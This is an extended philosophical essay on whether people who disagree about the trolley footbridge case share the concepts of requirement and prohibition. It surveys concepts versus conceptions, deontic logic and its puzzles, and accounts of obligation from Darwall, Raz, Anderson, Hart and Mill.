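# Sharing and learning the concepts of requirement and prohibition amid ethical disagreement

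## What it would be to share an ethical concept while disagreeing in ethics

People who disagree about right and wrong usually think they are disagreeing about the same subject. Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral thoughts and words mean and what, if anything, they are about. It has to explain how these people could be disagreeing about the same subject when they agree on so little else. The difficulty is easy to see with the deontic concepts, which concern requirement, prohibition and permission. An act is required if one must do it, so that not doing it is a violation. It is forbidden if one must not do it, and permitted if it is not forbidden.

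Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people on a track. Ana and Ben are standing on a footbridge over the track, next to a heavily built stranger. If one of them pushes the stranger off, his body will stop the trolley, which will kill him but save the five. Nothing else will stop it. Ana judges acts only by the total welfare they produce, and says pushing is required. Ben holds that nobody may use a person as a mere means, even to a good end, and says pushing is forbidden. They agree about the trolley, how many people would die either way, and the stranger's wish to go on living.

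Ana and Ben each think the other has made a mistake. Both take for granted that they mean the same thing by "forbidden", and that Ben is right or wrong to apply it to the push. If it turned out that Ben had only ever meant "against the railway's by-laws", they would have nothing to disagree about, since Ana can accept that the by-laws rule out pushing people onto the line.

### Concepts, conceptions and properties

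Concepts, in the sense used here, are what Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, call the building blocks of thoughts. Ana's thought that pushing is required contains a concept of pushing and a concept of requirement. She can use the same concept of requirement to think that keeping a promise is required, or to wonder whether voting is.

Two people can have the same concept without anything passing from one mind to the other. When two speakers each say "chair", they produce two instances (tokens) of one word (the type). Margolis and Laurence point out that two minds can likewise contain separate tokens of one type of mental representation. Laskowski and Finlay, in *Conceptual Analysis in Metaethics*, also treat concepts as psychological types, which is why different people can share them. Philosophers dispute whether a concept is fundamentally a mental symbol, an ability or an abstract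 meaning. We don't need to settle that dispute here, because two people can have the same type of symbol, have the same ability, or grasp the same meaning.

People can share a concept and still have very different views about what falls under it. In *Normative Concepts*, Eklund gives the example of two people, one of whom has known only cuddly dogs while the other has had traumatic encounters with them. They have different conceptions of dogs, where a conception is one party's view of what falls under a concept and why. Both may still be thinking about dogs, and the thought that dogs are dangerous may have the same truth conditions for both of them. Eklund adds that a difference in conception does not show whether two people have the same concept or different ones.

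Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, took the distinction from H. L. A. Hart and applied it to justice. He observed that people who disagree about the principles of justice can still agree that institutions are just when they draw no arbitrary distinctions between persons in assigning basic rights and duties, and when their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims. They can agree on this because each interprets "arbitrary" and "proper" according to his own principles. *Hart on the role of justice in the concept of law* (2022) finds a comparable division in Hart's account of formal justice, which combines an imperative to treat like cases alike with underlying legal criteria. The imperative alone does not settle which cases are alike. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) illustrates the distinction with parties who resemble Ana and Ben. Some think that justice comes down to counting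 each person's utility equally, and others think that it consists in respect for basic human rights.

Ronald Dworkin used the same device in the philosophy of law. As Rodriguez-Blanco explains, Dworkin objected to the view that people share a concept only if they share criteria for applying it. On that view, two lawyers with different criteria are talking at cross-purposes, which is a poor description of what lawyers do when they argue. Dworkin described such lawyers as holding rival conceptions of one concept.

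Ana and Ben seem to fit the pattern. On Ana's conception, an act is required when it produces more total welfare than any alternative. Ben's conception gives a central place to the ban on using people as mere means. They would share something like the definition given above, that one must do a required act and that omitting it is a violation. This definition is of limited help because it relies on "must" and "violation", which play the same role here as "arbitrary" and "proper" in Rawls's formula. Someone with no idea of a must or a violation would learn nothing from it, and Ana and Ben could both recite it while meaning different things by "must". Rawls himself thought that his distinction settled no important question and only helped him identify the role of principles of justice.

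Brun (2022), in *Re-engineering contested concepts*, raises more serious doubts. Sometimes, he argues, the parties agree only on a broader concept that covers the narrower ones they are using, as *flower* covers *rose* and *violet*. One theorist may be talking about direct democracy and another about representative democracy. Their agreement on democracy in general does not stop them from talking past each other, and using the same word makes this harder to notice. In other disputes, the parties disagree about the supposed core itself. Theorists of freedom disagree even about whether "free" takes one term, two or three (a person is free, or free from something, or free from something to do something). Brun suggests that a dispute may stay on one subject even without a common core, for example if the parties agree on clear cases, such as that Sweden is a democracy and North Korea is not. Ana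 and Ben also agree on clear cases; both say, for example, that torturing a stranger for amusement is forbidden.

A concept also differs from the property it picks out. Things have properties, and concepts represent those things. In Eklund's example, if Socrates has the property of being wise, the concept *wise* applies to him. Two concepts can pick out the same thing. Laskowski and Finlay give the example of Venus, which people can think of as the morning star or as the evening star. Suppose Ana is right that being required is the same property as producing the most total welfare, much as being water is the same as being H2O. There would still be two concepts. Ben grants that pushing would produce the most welfare but denies that it is required. He may be wrong, but he is not confused in the way that someone would be who denied that bachelors are unmarried. So even if Ana's theory of the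 property is true, we can't learn from it what she and Ben both have in mind when they think that something is required.

### Thin concepts and thick ones

The thought that killing is wrong is normative, meaning that it concerns what one ought to do and not only what is the case. Laskowski and Finlay trace this normativity to the concept *wrong*. The concept *killing* is not itself normative, and a coroner can apply it to a death without judging anyone.

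It is harder to say what makes a concept normative. Picking out a normative property does not seem to be enough. To illustrate this, Eklund imagines Martians who notice that humans take an interest in what they call "right", and who coin the word "thgir" for whatever property "right" stands for. Their concept picks out rightness, but their interest is clinical. They record which acts are thgir and never use the word to recommend or condemn anything. Eklund favours the view that a concept is normative because of its psychological role, for instance in deliberation and in guiding action, but he does not claim to have settled the question.

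Some normative concepts also contain a good deal of description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* credits Bernard Williams with calling these concepts "thick" and the rest "thin". Someone who calls an act cruel condemns it and partly describes it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, a man who calls Jane courageous praises her and describes her as willing to face risk. Someone who calls an act wrong, or required, evaluates it but gives almost no description. The boundary is not sharp. Williams said that the world guides the application of thick concepts, and Eklund replies that the world seems to guide the application of *good* as well. But the contrast is clear enough at the ends, and *required* and *forbidden* are at the thin end.

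Ana and Ben could have their argument without most of their thick concepts. Thick concepts often belong to the outlook of a particular society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions *chaste*, which belongs to one kind of sexual morality, and *noble*, which belongs to a culture of honour, and it allows that some societies may have no concept of courage. A person can also refuse a thick concept outright. Many people understand "lewd" but will not call anything lewd, because they reject the condemnation that normally comes with the word. It is much harder to refuse "forbidden" in this way, because someone who rejects the morality behind "lewd" will want to add that the conduct is not wrong, or not forbidden, and will then be using a thin concept to state the rejection.

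For this reason, the thin concepts are the natural candidates for a core that people share even when they disagree in ethics. If Ben calls the push a betrayal and Ana calls his refusal squeamish, each can object to the other's word. They still need a way to state what they disagree about, and they can do so with "required" and "forbidden".

Thinness makes it harder, though, to tell whether a speaker means the usual thing by a word. With "cruel", a listener can check whether the acts the speaker calls cruel involve suffering. "Required" contains so little description that the acts Ana calls required may have nothing else in common with the acts Ben calls required, so a listener has to find evidence elsewhere.

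### What needs explaining

Three questions now need answers. What do the concepts of requirement and prohibition contain? That is, which connections with one another, with blame and decision, and with the world must a person grasp to have them? What makes Ana's concept the same as Ben's? How could someone who lacks these concepts acquire them, starting from concepts and abilities that don't include ought, right, wrong, required or forbidden?

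The order matters because we can't tell whether Ana and Ben share a concept without some idea of what that concept is, or whether a newcomer has acquired it without knowing what would make the newcomer's concept the same as theirs.

People may share some concepts largely because of their surroundings. Rey (1998), in *Concepts*, describes a view on which people have the concept of water because they interact with H2O and defer to experts in defining it, not because of any internal facts about them. It is doubtful that this view could extend to *forbidden*. Ana and Ben would not agree on who the experts are, and philosophers have used a thought experiment, Moral Twin Earth, to argue that causal contact with a property does not explain how people share a moral concept. There is also an older doubt about how people could acquire the concept, since it is unclear whether any amount of knowledge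 about what is the case can lead a thinker to an ought.

### Three everyday signs, and how they mislead

People can usually tell that they share a concept, even if they have no theory of concepts. They can contradict each other, translate each other's claims, and accept the same inferences. Ana and Ben do all three. Each of these signs is evidence of a shared concept, though any of them can be misleading.

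When Ben says that pushing is not required, he and Ana both hear a denial of what she said. But people can seem to contradict each other when they don't. Laskowski and Finlay discuss the sentence "Ben ought to be at work", which can mean that Ben has a duty to be there or that he is probably there by now. If one colleague asserts it as a prediction and another rejects it as a claim about duty, they are not contradicting each other. A fierce argument is no better evidence that two people share a concept. Ana wants the stranger pushed and Ben wants him left alone, and they would argue fiercely over that even if their words had no meaning in common. Nor does the lack of a contradiction prove that the concepts differ. If one person says "I am hungry" and another says "I am not", they are using the same concept and do not disagree.

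Ana and Ben each translate the other's "forbidden" as "forbidden" so easily that they do not notice doing it. Translation is more noticeable between languages. Laskowski and Finlay suggest that the concept *wrong* may also be the meaning of the German "unrecht" and the Swahili "vibaya", but they warn that one normative word may express several concepts. Matching words by what they pick out can also mislead a translator. A dictionary for Eklund's Martians might well translate "right" as "thgir" because both words pick out the same acts. A list of right acts would then stay accurate in Martian, but Martian readers would find no advice in it.

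A translator can also make the opposite mistake and split one concept into two. Ana is a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, while Ben is a deontologist, who thinks some acts are forbidden even when they would have the best results. Suppose someone gives Ana the word "required1", for acts that produce the most welfare, and Ben the word "required2", for acts that his principles demand, and then says that the two never disagreed. Margolis and Laurence consider a similar move, which uses "good1" for goodness as deontologists understand it and "good2" for goodness as consequentialists understand it. They reply that one could do the same to the dispute between evolutionary biologists and creationists, with "human1" for humans who have primate ancestors and "human2" for humans who have none. That dispute is plainly about more than words, so being able to invent two words for Ana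 and Ben does not show that they were using two concepts all along.

Ana and Ben both infer "not pushing is forbidden" from "pushing is required", and "she is to blame" from "she did what was forbidden, and had no excuse". Chess players make the first inference too, without thinking about morality. A player in check is required to get the king out of check, so ignoring the check is forbidden. Two people could therefore agree on this pattern of inference while one was talking about morality and the other about the rules of a game. Many philosophers hold that morality has an authority that chess and etiquette lack. Eklund thinks there plausibly is such a difference, but finds none of the existing accounts of it satisfactory.

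Someone who refuses an inference may also still understand the concept involved. Philippa Foot claimed that nobody could consistently accept that a piece of behaviour causes offence by indicating lack of respect and deny that it is rude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with the step from "an overt sexual display" to "lewd", which many competent speakers of English will not take. These speakers understand "lewd" whether the step is invalid or it is valid and they merely dislike the word, like someone who admits that a fruit is a dried plum but will not call it a prune.

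Ana infers "required" from "produces the most welfare", and Ben refuses to. They can share the concept of requirement only if this inference belongs to Ana's conception of requirement and not to the concept itself. To tell which it belongs to, we need to know which inferences a person must accept to have the concept at all. The most likely candidates are inferences among "required", "forbidden" and "permitted" that hold whatever the act.

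## The logic of required, forbidden and permitted

Ana and Ben both infer "not pushing is forbidden" from "pushing is required", though Ben thinks the premise is false. Deontic logic studies inferences like this one, which depend on what the deontic words mean and not on which acts they apply to. These inferences resemble inferences about what is necessary and possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), Islamic thinkers had noticed the resemblance by the tenth century, and European thinkers before the fourteenth. McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, date the modern academic field to a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright.

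### One operator, three statuses

Let p stand for something a person might do, such as "Ana pushes the stranger", and let ¬p be its denial. Write Op for "p is required". The other statuses then follow by definition:

- Fp, "p is forbidden", means O¬p. It is required that p not happen.
- Pp, "p is permitted", means ¬O¬p. It is not required that p not happen.
- "p is optional" means ¬Op & ¬O¬p. Neither p nor its denial is required.

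The definitions can start with any of the three concepts. Von Wright started with permission and defined "forbidden" as "not permitted", as *The Logic of Morality* (2000) explains. So anyone who has one of these concepts and understands "not" can define the others. A newcomer therefore has less to learn, although this does not explain where the first concept comes from.

People usually take for granted that every act is exactly one of required, optional or forbidden. The definitions guarantee that every act is at least one of these, but they allow an act to be both required and forbidden. To rule that out, logicians add a consistency principle, Op → Pp: whatever is required is permitted.

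Requirement differs from necessity in one way. If something is necessarily so, it is so, but people often fail to do what is required of them. If Ana pushes the stranger, for example, that doesn't refute Ben's claim that pushing is forbidden.

### Best worlds, and two ways to rank them

Logicians usually interpret O using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could go. On the simplest version, Op is true when p is true in all the best worlds. An act is forbidden if it happens in none of the best worlds, permitted if it happens in at least one, and optional if it happens in some but not others. The consistency principle follows as long as there is at least one best world. If p were both required and forbidden, it would be both true and false in that world.

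Two further principles follow from the same rule. The first, axiom K, is that if Op and O(p → q) are both true, so is Oq. This holds because every best world contains p, and contains q if it contains p. The second, inheritance, is that if p logically entails q, then Op entails Oq. Together with the consistency principle and ordinary logic, these make up the system textbooks call standard deontic logic.

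To apply the rule, we also need to know which worlds to compare and what makes one better than another. The linguist Angelika Kratzer, following the philosopher David Lewis, treated these as separate inputs. Broome's *A Linguistic Turn in the Philosophy of Normativity?* illustrates her theory with the claim that you ought to thank a cashier who has handed you a receipt. The relevant circumstances determine a set of worlds, called the modal base, in which you have just received the receipt. The rules of politeness are the standard for ranking those worlds. The claim is true if you thank the cashier in all the highest-ranked ones.

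On the footbridge, the modal base contains the worlds that are still possible given the facts Ana and Ben agree on. In some of these worlds, one of them pushes the stranger, who dies while the five live. In the others, nobody pushes and the five die. Ana ranks the worlds by total welfare. The pushing worlds rank highest, so for her pushing is required. Ben puts the worlds in which nobody uses another person as a mere means above all others, and only then compares the number of deaths. Nobody pushes in his highest-ranked worlds, so for him pushing is forbidden. They apply the same rule to the same set of worlds and reach opposite verdicts because their rankings differ.

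This makes the distinction between concept and conception precise. The rule for "required" could be the concept that Ana and Ben share, while each ranking belongs to one party's conception. But if the ranking is part of what each of them is saying, then Ana's claim that pushing is required by the welfare ranking and Ben's claim that it is forbidden by his are both true. Contextualists about moral language accept something close to this. To contradict each other, Ana and Ben have to be making claims about a single ranking and disagreeing about what it is. Broome allows that there may be one final ranking that takes everything into account, but the formal theory works equally well without one.

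The rule that we ought to do what happens in the best worlds also ignores risk. The Stanford entry gives an example from the philosopher John Horty. A man can keep his five dollars or gamble them, and if he gambles he may win five more or lose what he has. In the best worlds he gambles and wins, so the rule implies that he ought to gamble. Few people would give him that advice without knowing the odds. The problem does not arise on the footbridge, because nobody doubts what a push would do, but a welfare maximiser who was unsure whether the stranger's body would stop the trolley would need a rule that takes the odds into account.

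### What Ana and Ben can both infer

If standard deontic logic is right, Ana and Ben should each accept the following inferences, whatever they think of the premises:

- If pushing is required, then not pushing is forbidden.
- If pushing is required, then pushing is permitted.
- If pushing is not forbidden, then pushing is either required or optional.
- If it is required to push the stranger and then call an ambulance, then it is required to push him.
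- If it is required to push, and required not to push without calling an ambulance, then it is required to call an ambulance.

Ben can accept the whole list because it doesn't commit him to pushing anyone. It includes neither the step from "produces the most welfare" to "required" nor the step from "uses a person as a mere means" to "forbidden". Those steps depend on how a person ranks the worlds.

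### "Must", "ought" and acts beyond duty

So far this account has used the best worlds to determine what is required. That seems too demanding, given how English speakers use "ought" and "must". "You ought to call your mother, in fact you must" sounds natural, while "you must call your mother, in fact you ought to" sounds odd. Linguists say that "must" and "have to" express strong necessity and "ought" expresses weak necessity. Kaufmann (2026) describes changing "ought" to "have to" as strengthening a claim into an obligation.

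The difference also shows up outside morality. In an example from Hohaus, Weingartz and Boomars (2024), the A-line is the only train to Harlem. It is natural to tell someone who wants to go there by train that they must take the A-line, and odd to say that they should. "Should" and "ought" seem to suggest that there are other acceptable but worse ways to do the thing.

One common explanation is that "ought" concerns a smaller set of worlds than "must" does. In Broome's version, "must" concerns all the worlds that rank sufficiently high, and "ought" concerns only the highest. A teacher must grade each exam and ought also to add useful comments, because the worlds with grades alone are good enough but the worlds with comments are better. Many languages form the weaker word from the stronger one. In *How to say "ought" in foreign*, Iatridou and von Fintel found that French, Spanish, Dutch, Greek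 and several other languages express "ought" by adding counterfactual marking to a word of necessity. French *doit*, for example, means "must", and *devrait*, literally "would have to", means "ought". In *Weak and strong necessity modals*, Silk (2022) offers a rival account, on which speakers use "must" to say that something is necessary as things actually are, and "ought" to leave open whether it is.

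It matters which of these words O stands for. Many logicians read it as "ought", but that reading can make sensible advice contradictory. An example from the Stanford entry is "Although you can skip the meeting, you ought to attend". If "can" means "it is permitted to" and "ought" means O, the advice becomes P¬p & Op, which by the definition of permission amounts to ¬Op & Op. The contradiction disappears if O means "must", since the speaker is then saying only that attending is better, not that it is required. A requirement, in the sense that concerns Ana and Ben, is therefore something that happens in all the worlds that are good enough, not just in all the best ones.

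This leaves room for acts beyond duty, which philosophers call supererogatory. If you borrowed a friend's car and promised to return it by noon, you must do so, but buying your friend dinner as well goes beyond what you must do. Suppose the stranger on the footbridge sees the trolley and could choose to jump. Ben might say that jumping would be heroic, and better than staying where he is, but that nobody could require it. Standard deontic logic can classify the jump as optional, along with scratching one's ear, but it can't express that the jump is admirable. The philosopher Paul McNamara has developed a richer system that can, with twelve statuses instead of the standard three.

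Ana can count far fewer acts like this as optional. She judges acts only by total welfare, so in her view the stranger is required to jump. She will call an act optional only if it happens in some of the worlds tied for best and not in others. If one way of spending a free afternoon would produce slightly more welfare than any other, it is required and the others are forbidden. She may be free to give a food bank either of two identical tins, but exact ties will be rare among choices that affect anyone.

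It seems more likely that Ana has a stern view about what is required than that she has a different concept of requirement. She defines "optional" as Ben does, and applies it when there is a tie. In Broome's terms, she thinks that only the highest-ranked worlds rank sufficiently high, while Ben draws the line lower. Similarly, a chess player with only one legal move still has the concept of a permitted move, even though every move is either required or forbidden.

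There is also a case for the other answer. If Ana uses "required" only to mean "best", Ben should translate it as "best", and his claim that the stranger's jump would be best but is not required should sound contradictory to her, like talk of a married bachelor. If she instead thinks the claim is false and would argue against it, she is using his concept. We can't use the inferences listed above to tell these cases apart, because they all hold for "required" whether Ana means "must" or "best".

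### What conflicts of duty put in doubt

The list is open to doubt. Suppose someone promises Jones to meet him at noon and promises Smith not to meet Jones at that time. Let j be the meeting. Then Oj and O¬j both seem true, which the consistency principle rules out.

Dropping the principle is not enough, because the rest of the standard logic then makes everything required whenever two requirements conflict. The logic lets one combine requirements, so O(j & ¬j) follows from Oj and O¬j. A contradiction entails everything, so by inheritance everything is required. Someone who had made two incompatible promises would be required to push strangers off footbridges. Logicians have tried giving up the rule for combining requirements, or inheritance, or the classical principle that a contradiction entails everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each of these repairs also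 blocks inferences that people want to keep. Suppose the same person must visit Tom, and must hand him a letter if the visit takes place. It should follow that the person must hand over the letter, even though the promises to Jones and Smith conflict, but this doesn't follow under any of the three repairs. Newer systems suspend the standard rules only for the requirements that conflict.

Another response is that the two promises create duties that count in favour of acting but do not settle what to do, a distinction made famous by the moral philosopher W. D. Ross. A parent who has promised to meet a friend for lunch has some duty to go, but if the parent's child is choking, the duty to get the child to hospital overrides it, so only one act is required all things considered. On this view, the consistency principle holds for requirements all things considered, which are what Ana and Ben are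 arguing about. Ben can grant that he has some duty to save the five and still say that pushing is forbidden.

Some people think there are also tragic cases, in which neither duty overrides the other and the agent will do wrong either way. If Ben came to think this about the footbridge, he would call both pushing and not pushing forbidden, and would give up the consistency principle. Ana would think he had made a mistake, since her ranking can produce ties but never conflicts, but it is less clear that she should think he had stopped talking about what is forbidden. Broome says one could argue that the ban on conflicts comes from the meaning of "ought". If so, Ben would be confused about a word he uses every day. It seems more natural to say that he and Ana disagree about ethics, in which case the consistency principle is not part of what they share.

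### Mailing the letter or burning it

The second challenge comes from the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross, who is unrelated to the moral philosopher Ross in this argument. In 1941 he pointed out that one can't derive "mail the letter or burn it" from "mail the letter". But Inheritance allows the corresponding step for requirements. Since "the letter is mailed" entails "the letter is mailed or burned", if mailing the letter is required, then mailing it or burning it is required. Someone who burns the letter could then claim to have met at least one requirement.

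A related example from the logician Arthur Prior is a problem for the fourth inference on the list. It is required that Jones help Smith who has been robbed. Jones helps Smith who has been robbed only if Smith has been robbed. By inheritance, it is required that Smith has been robbed.

Some philosophers defend inheritance and say that the conclusion of Ross's inference is true but misleading. Nobody who knew that John had to mail the letter would say only that he had to mail it or burn it, so hearers take the weaker statement to offer a choice. Others reject inheritance, though Danielsson (2008) emphasises in *Alf Ross igen* that not much of von Wright's original logic remains without it. The definitions of "forbidden" and "permitted" remain, as does the consistency principle. But Ana and Ben could no longer automatically infer that whatever a requirement logically entails is also required.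 They could still infer "required to push" from "required to push and then call an ambulance", but they would need another reason, perhaps that pushing is part of what is required and not merely something that follows from it.

### What to do after a violation

The third challenge, and the one that did most to change the subject, is a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. It consists of four sentences, which seem to be consistent and independent of one another:

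1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones doesn't go.

With g for going and t for telling, the obvious translation is Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t, and ¬g. The first two give Ot by axiom K, and the last two give O¬t by ordinary logic, but the consistency principle rules out having both. Moving the O in the second or third sentence avoids the contradiction, but that sentence then follows from one of the others, which it does not do in English.

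The third sentence is about what someone must do if they have already failed to do something else. Such requirements are common in ordinary moral life. Ben thinks that Ana must not push the stranger, but that if she does, she must call an ambulance. The second requirement can't be derived from the worlds he ranks highest, because she doesn't push the stranger in any of them. The usual remedy is to give conditional requirements their own rule, under which "if p, then q is required" is true when q holds in the best of the worlds where p holds. Kratzer's theory gives a similar result, because the "if" clause narrows the modal base.

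It is then unclear when one may drop the "if" from a conditional requirement. If one may drop it whenever the condition is true, then a man who is going to kill his mother is required to kill her gently, since that is the least bad way to do it. If one may never drop it, Ben can never conclude that Ana is required to call an ambulance, even when the stranger is lying on the track. A compromise is to drop the condition only once nobody can change whether it is true. On this view, Ana is required not to push, but once she has pushed, she is required to call an ambulance.

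Broome goes further and rejects axiom K itself. One of his examples comes from the rules for preventing collisions at sea. A ship that meets another head-on ought to turn to starboard, and ought not to turn to starboard without giving one short blast on the whistle. By axiom K, it ought to give the blast. But the captain might hold course, and a signal that the ship is turning would then be extremely dangerous. If Broome is right, the last inference on Ana and Ben's list is also invalid. Broome prefers a semantics that assigns to each world a list of the things one ought to do there. Almost no logic follows from it, and he thinks this is right because ethics, not the study of meaning, should settle how the things we ought to do are connected.

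Ana and Ben would still have the definitions that link "required", "forbidden" and "permitted". They might also have the consistency principle, if there are no tragic conflicts. But it would be hasty to remove an inference from the concept just because some philosophers reject it. People can reliably follow a rule and still describe it badly, as native speakers often do with grammar. The disputes over these puzzles are partly about how to describe an ability that everyone involved has.

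### The same pattern in law, etiquette and chess

Deontic logic would not distinguish morality from a game, even if logicians agreed on every rule of that logic, because chess players also infer what is forbidden from what is required. Broome's examples concern politeness and navigation. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) defines a prohibition as a requirement not to do something, as above, and applies the definition to a program playing the video game Pac-Man. The rules forbid the program from eating ghosts, although eating them would raise its score.

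Chess arguably fits the standard logic better than morality does, because its rules never both require and forbid the same move. For example, a player who touches a piece must move it, unless it has no legal move. Legislators try to make laws equally consistent but don't always succeed.

Broome's comparison of linguists and philosophers shows what Ana and Ben's list of inferences leaves out. Linguists treat "ought" as one modal verb among many. It can concern duties, predictions or desires, and the context usually settles which. Philosophers of normativity treat it as the name of something special. Broome thinks that both are right about part of the language, and he illustrates this with an imagined conversation at a cheese tasting. Given what you like, you ought to try this cheese, but given your health, you ought not to. You can accept both statements and still ask whether you ought to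 try it. This final "ought" is not relative to taste or to health, and Broome identifies it by its connection with decision: a rational person intends to do what she believes she ought, in this sense, to do.

Deontic logic relates deontic claims only to one another, so that connection is not one of its rules. A chess player can agree that the rules require her to move her king and still ask whether she ought to go on playing. Ana could accept every inference on the list and think of moral requirements as the chess player thinks of the rules of chess, while Ben thinks that moral requirements settle what to do.

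## What makes an act required or forbidden, and not just better or worse

Ben would advise a friend against taking the slow train, and he tells Ana that she must not push the stranger. He thinks there is something better to do in both cases, but that only the push would be a violation. Deontic logic doesn't explain the difference, because its rules work equally well for morality, chess and the law. Philosophers have looked for an explanation in penalties, deserved blame, the strength of reasons and what people could agree to. Most of them call morally forbidden acts "wrong" and moral requirements "duties".

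A good account should leave room for the common beliefs that some admirable acts are not required and that people sometimes do what is forbidden without deserving blame. It should not use the idea of requirement to explain requirement. If it is an account of the concept that Ana and Ben share, both must be able to accept it without changing their views about the footbridge. But an account of the property may imply that one of them is mistaken, as chemistry can imply that someone is mistaken about water.

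### Stronger reasons, and reasons of another kind

The simplest proposal is that an act is required when there is most reason to do it. Darwall (2017), in *What Are Moral Reasons?*, explains its appeal with the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. The likelihood of rain is a reason to take one, and the nuisance of carrying it is a reason not to. If the only umbrella within reach belongs to someone else, that is a further reason not to take it, and most people would call it a moral reason. This makes it natural to think that people are morally required to do whatever the moral reasons together most support.

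Darwall rejects this view. He imagines a consequentialist arguing with a follower of Samuel Scheffler, who argued that people may choose not to bring about the best outcome when it would demand a great enough sacrifice of them. The two agree that moral reasons most favour the best outcome, but disagree about whether people are always required to produce it. Ana and Ben could have the same argument about whether the stranger must jump. Their disagreement would make no sense if "required" meant "most favoured by moral reasons". Darwall traces the distinction to Francisco Suárez, who separated law from counsel in the early seventeenth century. Counsel does not become law, however weighty the reasons for it.

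This argument is about concepts, so being required and being most favoured could still be the same property. Darwall thinks that explaining requirement in terms of being most favoured gets things backwards, because it is hard to say which reasons are moral ones without mentioning requirement. Moral reasons can't simply be the reasons that apply to people regardless of what they want, since people may have such reasons to pursue knowledge or to look after their own future. He suggests that a moral reason is a fact that tends to make an act required. The fact that the stranger could save five lives by jumping tends to make jumping required, but the sacrifice may be great enough that he isn't required to jump.

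The legal philosopher Joseph Raz also thought that obligations differ from other reasons in kind, not in strength. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, gives the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch when an elderly relative urgently needs help. The relative's need may defeat the promise even if helping is not an obligation, so an obligation need not be a particularly strong reason. According to Heuer, Raz held that some obligations are "protected" reasons. The promise is an ordinary reason to go to lunch, and it comes with an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. It might exclude a more amusing invitation, but it does not exclude the relative's emergency.

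Raz's account allows for acts beyond duty, since people can have excellent reasons for an act even if none of those reasons is protected. It also allows for blameless wrongdoing, since someone who acts on an excluded reason may have an excuse. Raz explains obligation in terms of reasons, which are normative but not deontic. His explanation is therefore not circular, but it would not help a newcomer who had no concept of a reason.

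Raz's account fits Ben's view but not Ana's. Ben can say that the ban on using people as mere means excludes the five lives from consideration rather than merely outweighing them. Ana counts every effect on everyone's welfare, excluding nothing, and concludes that pushing is required. If "required" meant "supported by a protected reason", she would be asserting something she doesn't believe. Protected reasons may be a good description of what promises and orders create, but they can't be what both Ana and Ben mean when they call an act required or forbidden.

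### Penalties and threats

The logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed to define requirement in terms of necessity. Lobovikov, in *A New (Non-Andersonian) Attitude*, gives the definition as follows:

Op ↔ □(¬p → S)

An act is required if a sanction, meaning some bad consequence for the person who violated the norm, necessarily follows from not doing it. Smiley explains in *Relative necessity* that an act is forbidden if the sanction necessarily follows from doing it.

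Much of standard deontic logic follows from this definition. Suppose p is both required and forbidden. Then S follows whether or not p happens, so S is unavoidable. If we assume that S can be avoided (◊¬S), nothing can be both required and forbidden, which is the consistency principle. A tragic conflict would be a situation in which S can't be avoided.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Solutions to Exercises from Session 2 and some new Puzzles* shows that the definition also has some odd results. Whatever is necessary is required, so the stranger is required to jump or not to jump. Inheritance also holds, so Alf Ross's puzzle about mailing the letter or burning it returns. *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems* (Lokhorst 2008) describes a 1967 version in which Anderson used relevant implication, a stricter "if … then" whose first part must have some bearing on the second. This removes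 the result about the stranger, but not the puzzle about the letter. Instead of S, Anderson also used a different constant that he read as "the violation" or "the bad thing".

How much the definition explains depends on how we read S. If S is an actual penalty, such as prison or a beating, someone with no normative concepts could understand it. But then hardly anything is forbidden, because the penalty has to follow necessarily, and Ana could push the stranger without anyone finding out. If S is "the violation", it always follows, but only because a violation is doing something forbidden. Logicians can accept this circularity because they study how deontic claims relate to one another. But if the definition is to explain what a requirement is, S has to be something that accompanies every forbidden act, even an undetected one, and that we can understand without already understanding "forbidden".

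Even a penalty that was certain to follow would not be enough to make an act required or forbidden. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart describes a gunman who orders someone to hand over his money and threatens to shoot him if he refuses. We would say that the victim was obliged to hand it over, but not that he had an obligation to. "He was obliged" mainly describes his beliefs and motives, namely that he expected to be harmed and paid to avoid it. He would not have been obliged to pay if the gunman had only threatened to pinch him, because the harm has to be serious.

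Whether a man has an obligation does not depend on whether he expects or fears punishment. He may have an obligation to report for military service even if he is sure that nobody will catch him. Some theorists, among them the jurist John Austin, tried to account for such cases by defining an obligation by the likelihood of punishment, whatever the person himself believes. Hart replies that we can say without contradiction that the man had an obligation to report but ran no risk of punishment because he had bribed the police or the court. Hart's more basic objection is that breaking a rule gives other people a justification for reacting with hostility, and doesn't just make that reaction likely. A gunman's victim who refuses to hand over his money gives the gunman no such justification.

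Hart's own account starts from social rules. Under rules of etiquette, people ought to do things such as take their hats off, but calling this a duty would be misleading. People speak of duties and obligations when the general demand for conformity is insistent and anyone who deviates faces serious pressure. If that pressure consists only of disapproval, or works through shame and guilt, we tend to call the rule a moral one. A hardened swindler who leaves without paying the rent may feel no pressure, but he still had an obligation to pay. Hart's account describes well how a society comes to treat certain rules as binding. But Ana could agree that everyone around her condemns pushing people off footbridges and still say that pushing is required, so she and Ben can't be arguing about which rules their society has.

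### Blame that someone deserves

If wrongdoing justifies a hostile reaction, a better candidate for S is that the person deserves some penalty, whether or not one follows. Perhaps this is true of every forbidden act. Mill held a similar view in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he argued that we call an act wrong only if we mean to imply that the person ought to be punished for it, by the law, other people's opinion or his own conscience. He compares a duty to a debt. The creditor may have good reasons not to collect it, but the debtor would have no right to complain if the creditor did. We would like people to do other things too, and may admire them for doing so, while accepting that they are not bound to do them.

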